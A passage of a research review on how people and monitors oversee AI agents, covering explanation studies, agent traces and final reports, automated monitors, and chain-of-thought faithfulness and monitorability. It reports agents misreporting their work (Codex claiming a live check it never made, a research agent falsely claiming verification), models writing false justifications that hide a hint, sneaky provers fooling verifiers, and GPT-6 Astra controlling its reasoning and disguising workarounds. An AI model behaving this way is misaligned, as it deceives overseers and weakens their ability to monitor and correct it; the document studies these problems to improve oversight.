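Questions are harder to answer when several robots work together, because whether one robot acts may depend on another. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) found in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a direct extension of Hayes and Shah's method produced irrelevant details and could leave out the need for cooperation. In their search and rescue simulation, for example, a drone can rescue a victim only with a ground robot's help. They used facts like this about the task to choose what the explanation should mention.

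*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes a program that explains the behaviour of a team of robots. Each robot acts only on what it can observe nearby, so the team may complete its tasks in different orders. The program draws a diagram of which tasks must come before others and which robots do them. Its written answers use "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for tasks whose order is uncertain, as in "Task B may need to be completed".

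Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, who also used a version that displayed a separate flowchart for each robot. On average, participants answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. All concerned the plans in the summary, so the study tested whether people read it correctly.

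For the "why not" questions in a second study, 21 people saw a map on which the robots had failed to do a task, with an explanation of the missing conditions. They then used the explanation to predict the robots' behaviour on a second map. The study compared the new explanations with ones in Hayes and Shah's style, which the program made for each robot separately and then merged. People answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations (p ≤ 0.01), both for the "why not" questions and for the "when" and "what" questions.

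This encouraging result suggests that people can apply a condition they have read to another map, but each person answered only two "why not" questions with each method. The merged explanations may also have been a weak comparison, because they could omit the cooperation that decided the answer. A nurse with an unexpected parcel has a harder task if none of the conditions she has read mentions parcels.

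The method may also become less useful as teams grow. In the largest simulated warehouse, with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Summaries like those in the first study, which showed the three most frequent plans, would cover only three of those runs.

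### How new were the new situations?

Other prediction tests vary in how much their situations differ from those explained. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), four of the prediction tasks used a chain of causes that participants had already seen, but with different values. This would be like learning that the delivery robot turns back with a 10-kilogram load, then predicting what it will do with 12 kilograms. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people first watched agents play the video game StarCraft II, with causal explanations, simpler explanations or none. They then saw new behaviour and predicted the next action. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

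Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled a policy into a decision tree and had a language model explain the branch that led to the current action. For example, a rescue robot moving east may be exploring or going to clear rubble. If rubble is in view but the branch checks only for unexplored rooms, the robot is probably exploring. People predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful as ones written by a human expert. But they were predicting the rest of the run that the explanation described, so the study did not test whether explanations help in new situations.

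Zhang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 predict actions itself. In states where a robot that prioritized rescues was pursuing a short-term goal, an expert judged all 20 of the model's explanations correct. In states of the same kind, the model predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time with information from the tree, compared with 65% without it. The samples are small and the tree helped in most other cases, but correctly explaining one action evidently doesn't guarantee correctly predicting the next.

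A developer can partly check how well a description of an agent holds in new situations without recruiting anyone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracts logical rules from agents in a simulated warehouse with 32 shelves, then measures how often the rules apply to behaviour in a warehouse with 80 shelves, and in harder versions of both where the robots need only one shelf at a time. A hospital could take a low figure as a warning that the description of its robot no longer fits the building. But no people took part in the study, so even a high figure would not show that nurses could use the description.

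### Do explanations just make people more confident?

Some evidence supports the common objection that explanations make people more confident without improving their decisions. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people chose much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident, so those who saw random clips had more confidence than their choices justified. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what is missing from it. Zhang and colleagues found that people without specialist knowledge struggled to spot false statements in explanations. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study often said they understood a classifier after reading explanations that hardly helped them predict its output.

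But decisions can also improve when ratings don't, so a study that relies on questionnaires can miss the benefit of an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations and with none. The useful explanations significantly raised people's scores, but questionnaire answers showed no clear difference between the three conditions, and people who received no explanation were slightly more satisfied. Boggess and colleagues' team summaries also improved accuracy, but of the seven ratings they raised only completeness, even though participants learned how accurate their answers were before giving the ratings. The "when", "why not" and "what" explanations in the second study raised all seven.

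The objection is therefore too broad as a claim about all explanations, but it is harder to dismiss for unanticipated situations, where an explanation may stop being accurate while the confidence it produced remains. Testing this would require measuring both confidence and accuracy in cases the explanation doesn't cover. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses part of this design. It randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, asked them to identify what had caused an agent to do something unexpected, and measured their accuracy separately from their trust, satisfaction and mental effort. Identifying the cause of a past action is the technician's task, so a test for the nurse would also need to have participants predict what the agent will do next.

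Supervisors who study explanations in advance also have to remember them when something goes wrong. A display that shows the agent's current mode or reasons would avoid this, but supervisors would have to read it when they have the least attention to spare. The 747 pilots in the simulator had such a display and still often missed mode changes during difficult events. The automation they were supervising followed written rules, and a mode label contains less information than an explanation, so a better display might have helped them more, although a longer explanation would take longer to read.

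The display may also be wrong, because it relies on the same sensors as the robot. If the weight sensor fails and the robot turns back with an almost empty tray, the screen will report the tray as too heavy. A nurse who can see the tray may realise that the sensor has failed, but one who is watching several robots from another floor can see only the screen.

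## Can people find an agent's unexpected choices in its record of steps?

A language-model agent usually leaves a fuller record than a delivery robot does, much of it in ordinary language. A supervisor who was busy elsewhere can read afterwards what the agent did, but she may not notice that it made a choice she would have made differently.

These agents work in a loop. A language model receives a request and some view of its surroundings, such as a screenshot of a web page or the contents of a file. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model writes a final message to the user.

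The surrounding software records each action as a tool call and may save screenshots. The model writes the rest of the trace, including its plan, its comments on each step and its final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, argue that a system writing the account of its own work is new for research on trust in automation, where researchers had assumed that a designer decides what a display contains.

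In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning trace or logs, and 73.9% said they review its changes by hand. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited agent actions. Both findings could be right if people often glance at a trace when a task ends but rarely save it and review it systematically.

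### Gaps in the request

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a browser agent called Magentic-UI. One of its tasks was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. The request is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out details that affect the answer. These are whether the family lives in Washington State, since residents have their own prices, and which days they would go, since prices vary by day. Of three participants who noticed the daily prices, one wanted to use the average, one the highest and one the weekend price. Combined with the two residency options, these choices give six answers, each of which would be right for some family or user.

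To finish the task, the agent has to pick an assumption, and its choice may depend on something trivial. The aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed the user was not a resident. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the user was a resident. Someone who had checked the museum answer would have had no reason to expect the opposite assumption at the aquarium.

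Requests to coding agents have similar gaps. *ClarEval* (2026) creates them deliberately by leaving out information, removing a constraint or replacing precise wording with vague wording. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to choose the best setting for a classifier when nobody had defined "best". One setting was right 70% of the time and caught every case the classifier was meant to find. The other was right 80% of the time but caught only a third of those cases. The agent chose the second, which would be a bad choice if the classifier were screening for a disease. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that such assumptions become harder to correct once further work depends on them.

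### What people missed while the agent worked

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies with 12 people each. The participants worked for a large technology company and had experience with agents. They judged work that they had requested or were asked to imagine requesting. This is much like supervising an agent, except that nothing depended on their decisions.

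In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Besides the aquarium question, the agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart and save every tuna appetiser on a recipe website to a file. Participants could read the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They could also watch the browser live, take it over or try again.

Participants working with the agent failed one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium question, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these are not typical failure rates. They also graded leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

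In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed they were not residents, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching just then.

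Some participants saw a problem and accepted it. One remarked that the agent was not on the official website, then decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six relevant recipes and considered that good enough. People also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing what was available. A reviewer who knows only the original request therefore can't always tell whether a choice was an error.

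### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of summarising them. People looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The *flowchart* showed the main actions as connected boxes. The *citation* design explained the answer in a paragraph, with links from phrases to screenshots. The *specification* listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement met. Researchers prepared all three by hand, and the full trace was always available.

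| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The counts are calculated from the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The specification had the best results, but people spent over two minutes longer on each task with it than with the other designs. Each design also had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The study provides better evidence about why people made mistakes than about which design works best.

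### A quicker search for the same errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied the order and used each set of tasks with both interfaces, so this comparison is fairer than the previous one.

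They report the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

$$g=J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the results, and $J$ is a correction for small samples. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. With $s$ about 62 seconds and $J$ about 0.97, $g=0.97\times(-41/62)$, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

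| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7), errors missed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

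The interval shows which effects are reasonably compatible with the data. For the time taken to find errors, it runs from a very large saving to a slight delay. For accuracy, it includes a large improvement, so one can't be ruled out. The increase in confidence when people missed an error is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it only barely does. That interval seems to treat the judgments as independent, although one person could contribute two, so it is probably too narrow.

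The published averages imply that people found 13 of 24 errors with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. With the new interface, people were more confident about the errors they missed. This is the opposite of what a supervisor needs, though with so few judgments it could be chance.

Participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. A busy supervisor would probably check less, as several participants said they would in everyday life. The agent ran on GPT-5, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not necessarily make the remaining mistakes easier to find.

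### Why a wrong answer looked right

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". People also found real errors by comparing the agent's method with their own, but this comparison can detect only errors in the method. If an agent opens the right page on the right website but copies the wrong number, its behaviour still fits what the observer expects, so nothing prompts them to look again.

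Summaries make unexpected choices harder to find. "Searched the site for tuna appetisers" would be accurate whether the agent read the whole page or stopped before the last section. The detailed trace contains the difference, but participants found it too long to read closely. The flowchart gave the clearest view of the process, but people correctly judged the fewest wrong answers with it. The specification left out the process, but some people felt lost with it, and participants went back to the original trace more often than with the other designs. They ranked that trace best for checking an answer but last in overall preference.

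The mere presence of evidence also persuaded people. When several screenshots supported a claim, some participants didn't open them all. In the third study, a green tick could be wrong, because the researchers copied the agent's account even where the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

A trace also shows little about what the agent overlooked, because it records the steps the agent took. Participants wondered whether the agent had missed better sources. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Another pointed out that citations lead the reader to the same sources the agent used. To detect a missing source, a supervisor has to know that it exists or repeat some of the search.

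### What the final report leaves out

Many people rely on the agent's final report instead of the record of its steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report recovered about a fifth of the record of what kinds of action the agent had taken.

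A summary should leave some things out, such as a full list of the files the agent opened. The measure also matches each claim to at most one action, so a sentence that covers ten edits counts as mentioning one. It gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a folder. A bigger concern for supervisors is that reports covered just as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that didn't, so a thin report is not a warning sign.

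Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested an idea from Suchman, who studied the photocopier's users. She had argued that people use plans as a resource and often make their actions look planned only afterwards. The researchers calculated

$$\text{Repair}=C(R,P)-C(R,L)$$

where $C(R,P)$ is the share of the steps in the report $R$ that appear in the same order in the plan $P$, and $C(R,L)$ is the same share for the log $L$. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but in fact reads the file and edits it twice. If its report describes reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and two match the log. The repair score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

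The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log, although reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. If this holds more widely, reports are least reliable when something unexpected has forced the agent to improvise. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it doesn't show that the reports contained false statements. The researchers tried to count unsupported claims with a language model, but it agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99 claims and credited the agent far too often. They drew no conclusion from that count.

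### Can another program find the choices?

If people miss important choices in a long trace, a second language model could read the trace and point them out. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that what such a monitor can catch depends heavily on what it can see. Mohammadi took correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted one fault in each, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's reply to the customer stayed the same.

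A monitor that was given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the monitor always caught one of the four but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar problem. A research agent found the right essay title but falsely claimed to have verified every condition independently, and many automated checkers reported no error.

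Mohammadi's monitor had the support desk's written procedure to check against. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench for a harder problem, in which the monitor has to work out which choices a user would want to know about. It has three sets of 100 software tasks:

- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted conditions from a program's written requirements. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining requirements don't settle.
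- In *SilentSwap*, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its requirements but still passed its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- In *FeedbackTrace*, they cut off a record of a real coding session just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

In each set, the monitor must also point to the evidence. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models, first on the raw material and then with a method that organises it. For traces, the method groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and links related groups. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure whether the monitor identified the missing condition, the changed code or the disputed decision.

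| Task set | Raw material, weakest to strongest model | Organised evidence, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.61 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

Organising the evidence helped most models, but even the best-scoring models missed many choices. The task was also easier than real monitoring, because the FeedbackTrace instructions stated that every session contained such a choice. The set includes only choices that users objected to, so it leaves out any they never noticed, which are the ones they most need help with.

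Sun and colleagues examined why three of the monitors that used organised evidence missed choices. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitor sometimes didn't open the right file, or opened it without seeing the relevant part. But in roughly three-quarters of the misses, it had the necessary evidence and still failed to identify the choice. The same was true of every miss in FeedbackTrace. Similarly, the person who believed the log about the cart could have looked at the browser. Both monitors and people therefore need more than access to the evidence.

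A separate test measured false alarms on 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. Using the raw trace, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 with organised evidence did better, at 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, about 27% of GLM-5.3's alarms would be correct. A supervisor might accept that rate for a short list of questions at the end of a task, but she would still miss nearly half of the decisions.

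The researchers also ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks with and without a review step based on their method. In one task, extra training examples raised a classifier's score, but the review found that eight of the 80 examples came from the data used to test it, so the gain could not be trusted. In another, Codex reported that it had successfully checked a live service when it had only read a stored response. Sun and colleagues write that without the review, Codex did not disclose the key issue in any of the five cases. Their account of the classifier with two settings is less clear-cut, because Codex explained its assumption in the final report, though only after making the choice. Each task was run only once with the review and once without, so the cases are examples of what a review can catch and don't measure how often it will.

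### Looking up facts in a long trace

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for people who run several agents at once. Each agent has a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk shows a feed that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, the commands the agent ran and the files it produced. The user can interrupt an agent or change its task while it is working.

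Eight people answered questions about finished agent runs, each using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues asked participants about things such as the agent's overall activity, its output files and how it had spent its time, and gave them guidance on where to look. This suggests that a better layout helps someone who already has a question. A supervisor looking for an unapproved choice has to think of the question herself, which they did not test. The results are therefore compatible with those for Magentic-UI, where better navigation did not help people find more errors.

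VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents, is designed more for what people do after they find a problem. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by agents and preferred a record of observable actions. They also disliked having to choose between letting a mistaken run continue and starting again. VibeTrace lets users return to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there, which Magentic-UI's users had also asked for. Yan and colleagues report that people were more accurate and efficient with VibeTrace than with ordinary logs.

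### Which remedy suits which error?

The agent could have asked about residency before it started. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably all at once. But *CONTRA* reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, and proposes a separate method for finding questions whose answers would change the code. *SWE-Clar* (2026) first has an agent work only on finding and asking such questions. The agent is told to inspect the existing material, ask the client about anything not yet agreed, and avoid long general questionnaires. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which used 700 underspecified programming tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. That study and *SWE-Clar* used simulated users, who, unlike Magentic-UI's users, don't get tired of answering or change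 their minds halfway through.

Questions at the start would not have helped with the youth price, since nobody knew it would be missing. The agent could have interrupted the user when it failed to find the price, but a long task may involve dozens of such decisions. A list of assumptions lets the agent keep working and still shows the user what it chose. Participants praised these lists, and some used them to find errors. But two participants noticed that a short list may mean either that the agent assumed little or that the list is incomplete. In the experiments, researchers wrote the lists by hand. A deployed system would need a program to write them, and the AgentMonBench scores suggest that this program would miss many assumptions.

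Linking each claim to its evidence helps when the claim is specific and the evidence can contradict it. If the final report gave a youth price with a link to the page, a reader could see that the page listed no such price. But someone has to open the link, and the evidence comes only from sources the agent used. The third Magentic-UI study combined links with lists of assumptions, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

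The cart needed a different check because a log entry can record that the agent clicked "add" without showing that the item arrived, and more detail about the click would not help. An interface could show the cart's current contents beside the log, or a program could compare the two and warn the user if they differ. For files, AgentGUI shows previews beside the activity record, and its users answered questions about output files 74 seconds faster than with the dashboard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes previewing what an action will change before the agent takes it, but presents this as an idea to test. This approach works only for tasks that change something. The answer to the aquarium question is a number, which can be checked only against a second calculation.

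The missing recipes would probably have escaped all of these checks. The request was clear, the agent made no assumption that it could have listed, and every recipe in the file was on the website. A screenshot showed the heading of the unread section, but to use that clue, a supervisor would have had to notice that the agent never scrolled further.

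## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

The record of the recipe search showed that the agent stopped scrolling, but not why. Many language-model agents also write down their reasoning before they act. If the agent had written "the list seems to end here", a supervisor would have known what it got wrong. The learned policies in the Hanabi games and the robot experiments produced no written reasoning, so people had to guess their aims from hints or movements.

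The training of reasoning models also gives reason to expect the text to reflect how the model reached its decision. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this training in effect searches for the text that best helps the model reach a good answer, so the text should contain thinking that the model uses. Similarly, a person who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper writes down the intermediate figures because she can't hold them all in her head, and anyone can check them, but for 6 times 7 she writes only the answer. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that a model can't complete without writing out intermediate steps.

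### Readable, faithful and complete

To show a supervisor why an agent acted, written reasoning has to be *readable* enough for a person to follow, *faithful* to what determined the action, and *complete* enough to include anything that would change the supervisor's decision.

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. A parcel blocks its camera, and the robot goes back to the pharmacy even though it is carrying urgent medicines.

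| What the robot writes | Readable | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cam blk, ret ph, urg ovr" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The tray is too heavy, so I will go back." | Yes | No | No |
| "My camera is blocked, so I will go back." | Yes | Yes | No |

The nurse can tell at once that the first text is no use to her. The other two look equally good, but the second would lead to a technician adjusting the weight limit, and the third leaves out the urgency that would make her intervene.

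In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score reasoning on legibility (how readable it is) and *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks scored high. But a text can have full coverage without being faithful. The second text in the table could score well on both measures, because a person who believed that the tray was too heavy would also send the robot back.

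### When only the answer earns a reward

Developers often reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore how it got there. The wording of its reasoning can then drift, as long as the answers stay right.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. This happened even though the training included a small penalty for departing from the original model's output. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate with the trained model's.

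Later evidence is mixed. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that several ways of training small reasoning models on maths led to high accuracy but nonsensical text, especially when the training made the models' choice of words more random. But when OpenAI tracked two of its largest training runs in 2025, the models' reasoning became more informative at first and did not get much worse afterwards. OpenAI cautioned that this was only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

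Rewarding a model only for its answer doesn't require its written reasoning to be faithful, even if the text stays readable. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he doubted reinforcement learning encourages faithful reasoning at all. An Anthropic experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) supports his doubt. Models rewarded for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint in the question often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

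### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by rewarding the model for convincing a weaker one. Their *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* estimates whether each solution is correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
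2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, go into the verifier's next set of examples.

The prover's reward in the version that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

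where $V'$ is how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for that problem. The value of $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky one. Suppose the helpful prover writes a solution with $V'=0.5$. It earns 0.5 if the solution is correct and −0.5 if it isn't. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average earns −1, so the prover can lose more by being hard to follow than by being wrong.

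At the end of training, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the original's. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

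This training makes an argument easier to check, but not necessarily faithful. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility in their sense does not depend on how the prover actually reasoned. The method also needs problems with known answers, and there is no known answer for what an agent should do with a visitor's parcel.

Rewarding a model for convincing text can teach it to write text that is convincing but wrong. In one test, Kirchner and colleagues trained provers, the models that write solutions, only to raise the score given by a verifier model, whether or not the solutions were correct. When the verifiers were a thousandth of the provers' size, the provers wrote high-scoring solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time, until several rounds of training had made the verifiers more robust.

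An agent's private reasoning could deteriorate in a similar way. If developers penalise an agent for writing "I'll skip the eligibility check", it may learn to stop skipping the check, or it may keep skipping it and stop writing the sentence. Both avoid the penalty, but the second also removes the supervisor's warning. OpenAI therefore aims not to apply strong training pressure directly to its models' reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating a model's reasoning from its demonstration that an answer is correct, so that a developer could train the demonstration to be clear and leave the reasoning alone.

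### Testing whether the text gives the real reason

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that affects a model's decision and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to test questions. Exame reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These figures may make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Reasoning for No Reason* points out that a model could just repeat the hint, so it had no need to reason in writing. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures. If that held for a model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, changing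 the measure would raise the faithful share from 25% to over 60%.

OpenAI avoids part of this problem by measuring *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can work out particular facts about an agent's behaviour. In the 2025 study, the monitor had to detect whether a change such as a hint had influenced the agent, which steps the agent had taken, or whether its output had some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is

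$$g^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random half the time scores 0.25.

OpenAI found that in almost every test, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A smaller model that wrote more could match the ability of a larger one that wrote less and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power.

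Monitors also did better when someone asked the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the agent wrote before replying. A supervisor who asks an agent to explain itself but sees only the reply may therefore miss the most useful information.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better able to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, had treated models' lack of this control as reassuring.

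OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attributes most of the decline to missing text. Astra wrote less than Sol, and its reasoning was more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared passages of similar length, the gap between the two models narrowed as the passages got longer.

Some of the loss was in faithfulness. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning could miss an influence that the answer mentioned. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, where Sol wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a busy reader could easily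 miss a workaround described in Astra's terms.

OpenAI tested how well models can control their written reasoning by giving them questions along with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered a history question correctly, so it evidently didn't need written reasoning to recall the fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task did require.

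The system card's reasons for reassurance deserve some caution. Most of the worst results came from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, and it broke fewer rules than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, even when the monitor had access to both reasoning and actions, so missed violations could explain part of the difference.

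OpenAI is fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, so rewarding acceptable-looking text is probably not the main cause of Astra's increased control over its written reasoning. That control grew during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) later studied the two abilities separately at OpenAI. Models could do more without written reasoning if they predicted text better before reinforcement learning or had certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning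 as they become more intelligent.

Some architectures let a model do more of its work in internal numbers that nobody can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that models that reason this way limit what people can see, even if training puts no pressure on the text. Astra's *looped* design passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps.

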